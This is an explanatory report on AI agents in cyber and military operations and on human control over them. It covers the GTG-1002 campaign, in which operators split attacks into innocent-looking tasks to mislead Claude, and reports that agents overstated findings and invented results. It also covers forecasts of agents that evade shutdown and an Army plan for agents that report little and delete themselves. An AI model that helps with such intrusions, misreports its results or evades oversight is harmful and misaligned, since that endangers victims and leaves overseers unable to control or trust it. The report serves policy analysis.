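# AI agents in cyber and military operations and human control of conflict

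## What an AI agent is and which parts of a conflict can be delegated to it

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal it has been given. It plans its own steps, uses tools, observes the results and continues until it judges that the goal is met. Armed forces, intelligence services and their contractors have begun to give agents work that analysts, hackers and staff officers used to do, such as sorting intelligence, scouting computer networks and drafting plans.

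Suppose a commander watching a line of trucks orders an AI agent to find out whether the convoy is carrying a hostage. This order illustrates how an agent differs from older military software. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) uses a version of this order to explain why armed forces want agents.

A fixed program cannot act on the order. Its programmers set the conditions for an alert before deployment, such as a vehicle crossing a line, a battery running low or an object of a listed type appearing, and they did not include a hostage. An operator would have to translate the order into conditions the program already has, such as "report every truck that stops", and would also get reports of trucks unrelated to the hostage. When the sensors disagree, Davidovic expects such a program to show the reading with the highest confidence, perhaps with a count of the other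 sensors that agree.

A decision-support system is software that offers assessments or options to a human who formally decides. It could combine the camera, radar and radio reports on the convoy into one picture (data fusion), rank the trucks by how unusual each one looks, and recommend another drone pass where the information is poor. An analyst would still have to work out which signs might reveal a hostage, ask for them, and send the drone.

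An agent would start from the sentence as it stands. It might search the recorded video and find that three cameras picked up a little blue matching the hostage's clothing. Because the light was bad, it might then turn another sensor on that truck, and return an answer with a probability and its reasons. It would also have to handle conflicting evidence that no programmer foresaw. Davidovic gives the example of a drone feed that shows four vehicles, a patrol report of a "small" convoy, and an intercepted fuel request that suggests a different number. An agent can treat the mismatch as a clue, where an older system would average the figures or drop one. These cases are imagined, and Davidovic says it is unclear how far such uses have got in practice.

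An agent can also be part of a decision-support system, doing the work that leads up to a decision while a person makes the decision itself. The US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) launched such a system, called Agent Network, in June 2026. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options within seconds, while commanders remain in charge of every decision.

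### How an agent works

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that even the leading developers stress different properties. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a more practical test, under which an agent is a system that repeatedly gathers context, acts, and observes the outcome. A fixed workflow may use the same AI model, but its designer chose the steps in advance.

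The cycle usually centres on a large language model, an AI model trained on large amounts of text that can read and write ordinary language. The model receives the goal and any background the surrounding software supplies, then writes a plan. It then calls a tool, which is any function the software makes available to it, such as a database search, a piece of code or a request to a drone's camera. The result goes back to the model, which compares it with the goal. The model then either revises the plan and calls another tool, or stops and reports. A memory stores earlier results, in some systems across days and changes of shift.

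So the path to the answer is determined only while the agent runs, and it can differ from one run to the next. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that small variations accumulate because each step feeds the next. The same order about the same convoy could lead the agent to search differently and arrive at a different truck.

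*How are AI agents used?* (2026) distinguishes how much an agent can do from how independently it does it. An agent's tools determine which actions it can take, so an agent that can only read recorded video cannot move a drone. How independently it acts depends on its configuration. With the same tools, one agent may have to ask before every drone request while another reports only when it has finished.

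An agent, called the orchestrator, can pass parts of its task to other agents, called sub-agents. For the convoy, one sub-agent might read the patrol reports, another might search radio intercepts, and a third might work out that a radar reading of 45 miles an hour and a video estimate of 38 belong to the same truck. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency describes an orchestration layer that can run such tasks one after another, at the same time, or depending on a condition. Some systems create new sub-agents while they run, which the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, calls "spawning". The agents often exchange ordinary sentences, such as "we are now tracking trucks in an off-grid area". A sub-agent may therefore receive only another agent's summary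 of the part of the commander's order that seemed to concern it.

### What delegation hands over

Delegation means giving an agent a task and the authority to make the choices the task involves. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegation from only dividing up work, because delegation also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome.

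The commander who asks about the hostage delegates the search and also the choices of which feeds to trust, how much confidence is enough, and whether an unclear result calls for another sensor or a question to a human. In older systems, programmers fixed the points at which the software must request human input. An agent's designers can write such rules too, but a language model then interprets them, as Davidovic observes. When an orchestrator passes a subtask to another agent, it passes on some of these choices as well. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a slight mismatch of intent can spread through the whole of a long chain of agents if each one simply complies.

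How much this matters depends partly on the level of the decision. Strategic decisions set the purpose of the conflict, such as getting hostages back without widening a war. Operational decisions determine which campaigns serve that purpose, such as a rescue or an effort to cut the roads that supply the captors. Tactical decisions cover the individual steps, such as which truck to watch and with which camera. The choice of campaign affects these steps, because commanders planning a rescue would protect a convoy until rescuers arrived, while commanders trying to cut off supplies would treat the same convoy as a target.

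Agents seem to fit best at the tactical level, where tasks are short and numerous, but the technology does not limit them to it. Richard and colleagues outline a planning system that takes a campaign objective, has separate sub-agents model supplies, strikes and intelligence needs, and revises its options without human prompting as the situation changes. In another of their scenarios, a system translates strategic direction into guidance for the levels below. They wrote these scenarios to examine testing methods, not to describe fielded systems. The scenarios still show that an agent can help decide what a purpose means in practice, even when people have set that purpose.

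### Kill chains, cyber operations and the loop

The kill chain is the sequence of finding and identifying a target, deciding whether to strike, striking, and assessing the result. The commander's order is part of this sequence, even though it sounds like a request for information, because the convoy may become a target within minutes if the answer is no.

An offensive cyber operation means entering or disrupting another party's computer systems to spy, sabotage or gain military advantage. Operators first study the target network from outside (reconnaissance), then gain entry and widen their access (intrusion). Next they carry out their task, such as copying information or disabling a service, and finally they assess the effect and decide whether to stay or withdraw. Many operations never go beyond spying. Some definitions are narrower than this one. Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, two Dutch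 officers and scholars, centre theirs on manipulating, disrupting or destroying systems and data, and write in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025) that no single definition is generally accepted.

For both kinds of sequence, people describe human involvement by where the person is relative to a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts and a person can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene before the action takes effect.

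These labels fit a single action better than a whole operation. In the convoy case, a commander might be in the loop for a strike, on the loop for the drone's flight path, and out of the loop when the agent discards a blurred image it rates as useless. Describing an operation as having "a human in the loop" therefore means little unless one knows which actions need human approval. Pouw and Pijpers judge that people generally stay in the loop while they plan a cyber operation, but that the quality of their oversight declines during target selection, execution and monitoring. This is a legal assessment, and they give no measurements.

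### Which functions can be delegated

The harm an error does depends on whether anyone can undo it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorised it. Tomašev and colleagues give the everyday examples that a person can discard a drafted email but cannot recall a sent one, and that flagging a database entry is easier to undo than deleting the database. Military and cyber work also includes both reversible and irreversible actions, sometimes within one function.

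The table describes arrangements in which a human formally makes the decision. An operator could configure many of the same agents to request human approval for fewer actions.

| Function | What an agent can do | What a human still decides | How reversible an error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Sort reports, combine sensor feeds, propose what an object is or who a person is | Which question to ask, and whether to act on the answer | Easy to correct while it remains a report; irreversible once a lethal strike has relied on it |
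| Reconnaissance | Direct sensors, map a network, look for weak points | Where to look, and what risk of discovery to accept | Analysts can redraw a wrong map; they cannot make an adversary forget a probe that it noticed |
| Intrusion | Enter a system, widen access, copy or alter data | Whether to enter, which systems are off limits, when spying may turn into disruption | Partial: operators can withdraw and sometimes restore data, but damage may already have spread to other systems |
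| Planning | Draft courses of action, estimate supplies, rank options | The purpose, the limits, and the choice among the options | Full until orders go out, though a commander may never notice that a good option is missing |
| Response | Isolate machines, block traffic, propose countermeasures | The limits set in advance, when to halt the agent, any action outside one's own network | High for a blocked connection, low for deleted records, very low for a counterattack |

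Responding to an attack leaves the least time for human approval, because a defender who waits for it may lose the network. People therefore have to make much of the decision beforehand, by setting limits on the agent. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) accordingly advised setting explicit limits on autonomous planning and execution, having ways to halt an agent, and reviewing its actions and reversing them where necessary.

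The joint guidance from the five countries' agencies is stricter. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and hardly anything in the table would meet that standard. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, co-wrote the guidance. About a month after it appeared, the Department announced Agent Network, whose uses include targeting.

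### Who settles the decision

Suppose the agent reports that the hostage is probably in the third truck, and the commander approves a strike on the first. The commander saw only one conclusion and a few supporting images, though by any of the usual labels a human was in the loop. The agent had chosen which cameras to consult, which conflicting report to set aside, and when to stop looking. According to Richard and colleagues, an agent that selects its own sources acquires some decision rights, because the selection determines what information the commander has to reason with.

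Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor who relies on a police officer's account. The officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and owned the same type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor formally decides to charge, but anyone asking why an innocent person faced a murder charge will look first at what the officer included and omitted. The comparison is imperfect because the officer knew about the alibi, whereas an agent may never have queried the camera that recorded it, in which case nobody in the chain knows that anything is missing.

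A human may thus keep the formal decision while others make the choices that determine it. The agent and its sub-agents make some of these choices, and the people who set its tools and limits long before the operation make others. Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking, can reduce the human's share further. The disputed standard of meaningful human control requires a person to have enough knowledge, time and power over a system for its effects to be attributable to that person. Judging whether the commander on the road met that standard would require knowing what else the commander could have seen, how much time there was to look, and what would have happened if the commander had refused.

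## How AI agents carry out cyber operations

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, detected a spying campaign in which agents running on Claude were breaking into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic could observe how the group used Claude, so its account shows where people stepped in and where they left the agents to carry on.

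### GTG-1002 phase by phase

The operators built their system around Claude Code, an Anthropic product that lets Claude run commands on a computer. Claude acted as the orchestrator and split each attack into small technical tasks for sub-agents, which were also instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators misled Claude about the overall purpose. Most of the hacking tools were open-source ones that security testers use. The group's own code mainly connected these tools to the agents.

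People chose the targets, which included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Once an operator gave them a target, the agents began reconnaissance with little guidance. They worked on several organisations at once and kept a separate record for each. In one of the successful intrusions, they mapped the internal network and identified the databases and other systems that seemed most valuable.

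The agents then looked for a weakness, wrote code to exploit it and tested whether the code worked. At this point they had to stop and report, and a person decided whether to go ahead with the intrusion. In Anthropic's example, the agents' work took one to four hours and the person's two to ten minutes. The reconnaissance and the test had already touched the target's systems, so a defender could have noticed the operation before anyone approved the intrusion.

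After approval, the agents entered the network, collected passwords and other credentials, and tried them on one system after another to find out where each one worked. People reviewed what the agents had collected. Anthropic is slightly inconsistent about what else people had to authorise at this stage. In one place it says they had to approve any use of stolen credentials to move through the network, and in another that they had to approve only access to particularly sensitive systems.

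The agents had the most freedom when they collected data. They searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value. In Anthropic's example this took two to six hours. A person then spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving the final list of what to take. Before that approval, the agents had already downloaded account records and created a hidden account that the group could use to return.

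The agents also recorded what they found and did throughout the campaign, so operators could pause an intrusion, resume it days later or hand it to a colleague. Anthropic has some evidence that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

### How much of the work the agents did

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and people did the rest. It inferred this from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. People can't type that fast, so the pace is good evidence that software was running many steps in a row without waiting for a person.

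Anthropic's account is weaker evidence for the percentage of work done by the AI. Anthropic does not say what it counted as a unit of work, and it could see only what passed through Claude. If the operators spent hours using other tools or arguing about targets, the total leaves those hours out and overstates the AI's share. A count of steps also gives choosing a chemical company as a target the same weight as scanning its network once.

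The Claude agents frequently overstated their findings and occasionally made things up. They reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators therefore had to check every claimed result, which used up some of the time the agents had saved. Anthropic regards this unreliability as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders can verify little of Anthropic's account and must take its word for the attribution and the percentages. The company named no victims and published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other defenders could have compared with their own records. It also gave no evidence that the Chinese state was behind the group, and researchers who cited the case in March 2026 called that sponsorship only "likely". Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since it sells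 the model and argues in the same report that defenders need it. Still, there is little reason here to doubt that the campaign happened. Anthropic was describing the misuse of its own product, and it says it notified affected organisations and the authorities, who could have contradicted it.

### The Mexican and Taiwanese cases

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used two commercial AI products, Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to help break into several Mexican government bodies. The Israeli security company Gambit Security investigated. According to its first findings, reported in Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the attacker had Claude look for weaknesses in government networks, write code to exploit them and find ways to automate the theft of 150 gigabytes of data. Gambit's full report, published in April,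 found that a single attacker had used the AI tools from reconnaissance to data analysis, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*.

People steered this operation more closely than GTG-1002's operators seem to have steered theirs. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) describes a campaign that combined manual techniques with automation. TechNadu's *Claude Code Weaponized in Mexican Government Cyberattack, Exposing Roughly 195 Million Identities* reports that the attacker sent Claude Code more than 1,000 prompts. That averages about a hundred per organisation. Gambit nonetheless said that the AI "functioned as the operational team". Both descriptions could be right, since a person can give frequent orders to a team that does all the technical work.

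The scale of the theft is disputed. Mexico's tax authority and national electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. The figure of 195 million must refer to records rather than people, because Mexico's population is about 130 million.

In August 2026, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs disclosed a July attack on its government agencies. Blanchard and Satter (2026) report in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* that, according to the ministry, overseas hackers had combined manual operations with help from AI agents. The ministry said it had established the source of the attack but did not disclose it, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*.

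A day before the ministry's statement, the Israeli security company Dream had described a campaign against an unnamed Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. Dream had recovered the agents' roughly 1,400 working files, which showed 12 waves of attack over about four days, with up to eight agents working in parallel on different targets and techniques. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, the agents mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They also scanned the systems of Taiwan's nuclear safety agency for weaknesses. SecureWorld dates the waves to early July. Taiwan's cybersecurity institute began issuing warnings on July 20, so if both accounts describe the same attack, the agents had finished before the first warning.

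The headline's phrase "fully autonomous" is a stronger claim than the ministry made. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, told Blanchard and Satter that a person still had to choose the target and set the objective. Dream found signs of a Chinese-speaking operator, but according to SecurityBrief Asia, nobody has linked the campaign to a state or a known group. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters.

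Within the objective, however, the agents made many of the choices an experienced hacker would make. They ranked the possible routes, changed course when a technique failed and looked up alternatives online before trying again. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous end-to-end AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, who says that the agents "invented nothing new" and got in through familiar weaknesses.

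The three cases do not establish a trend in autonomy because nobody has applied the same measure to all of them. Anthropic estimated the AI's share of the work, Gambit counted prompts, and Dream counted agents and waves.

### What the strongest models can do in tests

Controlled tests show more clearly what agents can do without help, because the testers know exactly what a person contributed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended simulated company network.

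The institute then spent five months working with the American security company SpecterOps to build a much harder range called Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Zero Energy represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted route for attackers. The models received only access to the network and an objective, which was to gain administrative control over the research part of it.

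AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Twelve successes in twelve runs are still compatible with a true failure rate of about one in five.

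The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen models work this way in its ranges before, and it goes beyond what Hogue-Spears saw in the Taiwanese case.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several conditions that made the test easier than a real operation would be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The range ran automated protection software, but no human or AI defender watched the network or responded to alarms. One of Windows's built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. AISI had also intended the models to break into the outer machines first, but a setup error let them reach internal services without doing so.

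Other conditions probably worked against the models. Zero Energy had none of the forgotten accounts and old equipment that fill real networks and give an attacker more openings. AISI also thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is perhaps more relevant to most current operations.

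The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on challenges that used real software and hardware, and found large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the challenges Irregular rates as easy, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". The difficulty ratings are evidently rough, since GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

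OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" on its own risk scale. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by finding previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and writing working attacks on them without human help. AISI said its results support the rating. The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which it tells all organisations that the progress of these models changes their calculation of risk.

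### When agents might run whole campaigns

Zero Energy tested one intrusion. In March 2026 researchers proposed the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent", or HACCA, for systems that could do far more. Such an agent could start an offensive cyber operation and sustain it to the end without human supervision. It would be roughly as capable as a sophisticated criminal group, carrying out operations that would otherwise take about ten experienced hackers several months and up to $1 million.

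By definition, a HACCA must be able to carry out multi-stage attacks on well-defended networks and stay hidden in them for weeks or longer. It must also keep itself running, which means setting up its own infrastructure, obtaining computing power and money, coordinating its copies and evading attempts to shut it down. GTG-1002's agents depended on people for much of this, including their accounts at Anthropic.

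The researchers used "time horizons" to estimate when HACCAs might become feasible. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for the tasks the model can complete at a given success rate. The researchers set a rough threshold of one working month, or about 192 hours, at a 50% success rate. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the time until models reach that threshold is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(192 ÷ current horizon in hours).

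One forecast estimates when AI agents will reach a time horizon of 192 hours. For cyber tasks, it starts from a horizon of 1 hour and 20 minutes in mid-2025. Reaching 192 hours takes about 7.2 doublings at eight months each, or nearly five years, which gives the second quarter of 2030. For software engineering, it starts from 6 hours and 34 minutes in December 2025 and uses a doubling time of seven months, which gives the fourth quarter of 2028. The range is presented as a sketch, with a warning that the trends might not hold.

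According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute made its eight-month estimate for cyber tasks in November 2025 and had shortened it to 4.7 months by February 2026. The research firm Lyptus Research tested models alongside ten security professionals and estimated 5.7 months for the period since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The table repeats the calculation with these newer rates.

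| Type of task | Starting horizon | Doubling time | One-month horizon reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, original forecast | 1 h 20 min, mid-2025 | 8 months | Second quarter of 2030 |
| Cyber, Lyptus rate (The Decoder) | 1 h 20 min, mid-2025 | 5.7 months | Fourth quarter of 2028 |
| Cyber, newer AISI rate | 1 h 20 min, mid-2025 | 4.7 months | Second quarter of 2028 |
| Software, original forecast | 6 h 34 min, December 2025 | 7 months | Fourth quarter of 2028 |
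| Software, newer rate, 80% success | 55 min, December 2025 | 4.2 months | Third quarter of 2028 |

So the later end of the forecast is now about two years earlier, and the estimates cluster in 2028. The last row uses a stricter success rate because some steps of a campaign allow only one attempt, and failing one can expose the whole operation. At the original seven-month rate, the stricter standard would have put the software date in mid-2030.

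Even these dates may be too late. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested after February, did substantially better than the 4.7-month trend, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. AISI's doubling time is also for an 80% success rate, while the starting horizon in the table is for 50%, although as of November 2025 the two horizons had been doubling at the same pace.

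Few measurements exist for the longest tasks. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, a sixteenth of the threshold, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. The newest models complete nearly all of them. Zero Energy does not extend these measurements to longer tasks, because its 15.4 hours are the model's working time rather than an expert's.

Faster doublings on hacking tasks do not settle the other half of the definition either, because none of these tests required an agent to pay for its own computers, stay hidden from a human defender for weeks or survive an attempt to shut it down. If one of those abilities develops slowly, it will determine when agents meet the full definition. On the evidence of December 2026, breaking in may stop being the obstacle well before 2028, at least on unmonitored networks.

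### What delegation changes for attackers

Labour has been a large part of the cost of an offensive cyber operation. Preparing one can take skilled people months, so a state with few such people must be selective about its targets. Agents let an attacker replace some of that labour with computing. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models on earlier ranges, found that performance rose steadily each time the computing budget was multiplied, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker who can pay for a longer run may therefore get further without hiring anyone.

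A cheap model can be cost-effective even if it usually fails. The expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, so a model that costs $20 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten costs $200 per success, not much more than GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. This calculation holds only where failure carries no penalty. An attacker can test code on a private copy of the target's software as often as the budget allows, but a failed attempt on the real network may alert the defenders.

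Agents also change how many targets one person can handle. Suppose an operator approves intrusions at the pace in Anthropic's example. If each decision takes ten minutes and the agent works for an hour between decisions, the operator could run about six intrusions at once. With two minutes and four hours, the number rises to about 120. The operator's attention then limits how many intrusions can run, and checking false findings takes up some of that attention. The easiest way to raise the limit is to review each request less closely.

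Attackers have begun to use these advantages outside a few well-known cases. In late November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers were using agent software meant for testing an organisation's own defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said the technology increased the attackers' speed, scale and persistence and lowered their costs, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new.

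### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same abilities, and the clearest gain so far is in finding and repairing flaws. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system fixed more than a thousand in one month. Agents also help after an attack, as when Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyze the data GTG-1002 left behind.

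For several months the defenders' gains from AI were easier to see than the attackers'. In September 2026 software makers were releasing fixes at a record rate, and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. The NCSC's Dave Chismon nevertheless expected AI-enabled attacks to grow, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Part of the reason is probably that a defender's agent can damage the network it is meant to protect. If it blocks the wrong connection, it can stop a hospital or a bank from working, so its owner has good reason to make it wait for approval. An attacker whose agent crashes a server may lose access or be discovered, but the damage is to someone else's network.

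A patch also protects only the organisations that install it. The attackers whom the NCSC described in November were using weaknesses that defenders already knew about, and finding new flaws faster does little to help organisations that haven't fixed the known ones.

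## Who directs the operation: armed forces, contractors and AI companies

Nobody has publicly shown whether anyone ordered the hackers to attack the Mexican and Taiwanese governments. The United States has disclosed more about how its officials assign work to AI agents. In its armed forces, authority runs from the president and the secretary of war through a military command to the people who supervise an agent. A presidential memorandum of August 2026 created a second chain of command, through law enforcement officials to private companies. The companies that develop AI models are in neither chain, but they influence what an agent will do because they train the models and write the terms of use.

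### The Pentagon's order to move fast

In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed the American military to become an "AI-first" force. His memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), lists seven priority projects, including Agent Network, the system for commanders that the department launched in June. Its remit in the strategy runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which taken literally covers everything from choosing a campaign to carrying out a single strike.

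At the launch, the Department of War said more cautiously that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two descriptions are compatible, since an agent can help carry out a strike by passing on coordinates or assessing the damage while a person picks the target. Still, the unclassified strategy does not reserve any decision for a human, though the department's rules on autonomous weapons are in a separate directive.

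The strategy also gives testers inside the department less power to delay deployment. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite pursue what its users intend. He told officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Project leaders must report monthly on how fast they are deploying AI, and budget officials will review exercises that make no meaningful use of it.

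Suppliers also gain some influence. Agent Network builds on command software from the technology company Palantir, and a newer company, Lumbra, supplies the technology that coordinates the agents. The designer of an orchestrator helps determine which part of a commander's order each sub-agent receives, and therefore what the commander gets back.

### Army Cyber Command's agents

Army Cyber Command runs the Army's defensive and offensive cyber operations. It already uses agents to search the Army's networks for intruders, according to TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions as humans keep control*. A unit of about ten people, Task Force Lexington, trains each agent for a job that a soldier or civilian also does, such as data engineer or exploitation analyst. Each agent must pass a qualification check before it gets a mission, and people correct and retrain it when it makes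 a mistake.

Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, head of US Army Cyber Command, said in October 2026 that all of this work was "human-in-the-loop" for now. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board within the command decides which tasks an agent may do without supervision.

Such a board shifts influence away from the operator by judging a type of task in advance. An operator who approves actions one at a time can refuse one because something about the situation looks wrong. If the board misjudges a type of task, the agent can repeat the error on every run until somebody notices. Ceder does not report who sits on the board or what an agent must show to get its approval.

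Eubank also claimed that an agent could finish in two days work that took an analytics support officer six months. Ceder reports no measurement behind the figure, and a single task may not be typical. If it were, supervision would be harder. Ceder writes that the agents check in with the human team daily, so at Eubank's rate each check would cover about three months of an officer's work, which nobody could review line by line in a day. Ceder also describes personnel as watching agents perform routine tasks, which sounds closer to a human on the loop than in the loop.

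The command expects to loosen its supervision of agents. Eubank said that agents train in an isolated test environment, then move into the Army's network, where they work under guardrails that people "incrementally reduce" (*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026). He said that no agent had yet strayed. By then, his staff had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team (a unit that defends networks) made up of agents.

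### What the ECHOTRIBBLE documents require

ECHOTRIBBLE is Army Cyber Command's programme for agents that would move through computer networks by themselves, find targets and "neutralize" them. Stanciuc (2026) traced its history through public records in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*. Companies submitted 65 white papers, five companies presented their ideas in October 2026, and on October 8 the command's technology centre and its partner organisation picked one, which they have not named. According to the programme's public web page, the tool must be able to "operate with minimal human oversight", including on systems with no connection to other networks.

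*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) quotes a leaked question-and-answer sheet for vendors in which the command describes the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. Neutralizing a target could mean disabling it temporarily or permanently, or deleting it. *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of Biddle's article, reports that the Army could give the agents "predefined triggers" that determine what they attack and where, but that it also wants "Self-Directed Behavior". To avoid discovery, the agents would report back as little as possible and delete themselves when finished.

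An agent that hardly communicates cannot ask for permission at each step. People would have to direct it before launch, by choosing the target, setting the triggers and deciding that the agent is ready. The agent would then choose its own route. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security company Abundant, asked Biddle whether an agent might pass through an American water utility because the adversary had hidden its control equipment there, and disable the utility as well. In that case, a commander would have authorised the attack on the adversary without considering the utility. The supplier's engineers would also help direct the operation, because they would turn words like "threat" and "neutralize" into instructions the software can follow.

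Eubank's statement is consistent with these documents, because he was describing current work and ECHOTRIBBLE was still a plan. In its slides, the Army scheduled a prototype for about November 23, roughly six months after work was due to start. But the Army did not choose a bid until October and had not yet signed a contract, so six months of work would end in April 2027 at the earliest. The command did not answer Biddle's questions about how it would prevent accidental damage, and it has not explained how the governance board would treat a weapon whose specification calls for little oversight.

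The Army is also buying agents for defence through Project Griffin, which is meant to produce agents that read data from network sensors and take defensive action automatically. It chose Amazon Web Services and the technology company World Wide Technology to support the project (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). Col. David Bergmann called such partnerships "a national security imperative" because companies set the pace in AI. An Army official quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) worried that if adversaries successfully attacked the agents, the Army would be more exposed than before.

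### Evidence from other countries

The public evidence on China comes from victims and from companies that investigated attacks. It shows some of what the operators did, as in the GTG-1002 campaign, but not whether an officer, an intelligence official or a contractor set the objective. We have no Chinese documents comparable to the American strategy or the ECHOTRIBBLE papers, so we cannot compare how the two countries supervise their agents.

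A European armed force that built its agents on an American model would depend on a US company and the US government, either of which could disable the agents. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, July 2026) describes a US export-control order that required Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and in effect disabled the models for every customer. Csernatoni and Pawlak want the European Union to reduce this dependence. Their evidence concerns the supply of models, not how European commanders would supervise agents.

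None of this supports a comparison with Russia or Israel. Their arrangements could be stricter than the American ones or looser.

### Private companies against foreign criminals

On August 12, 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum that lets private American companies hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The memorandum, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), allows approved companies to secretly collect information from the groups' systems and to disrupt or destroy those systems. Law enforcement runs the programme through two directors, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security. The armed forces and intelligence agencies take part mainly to keep operations from interfering with one another.

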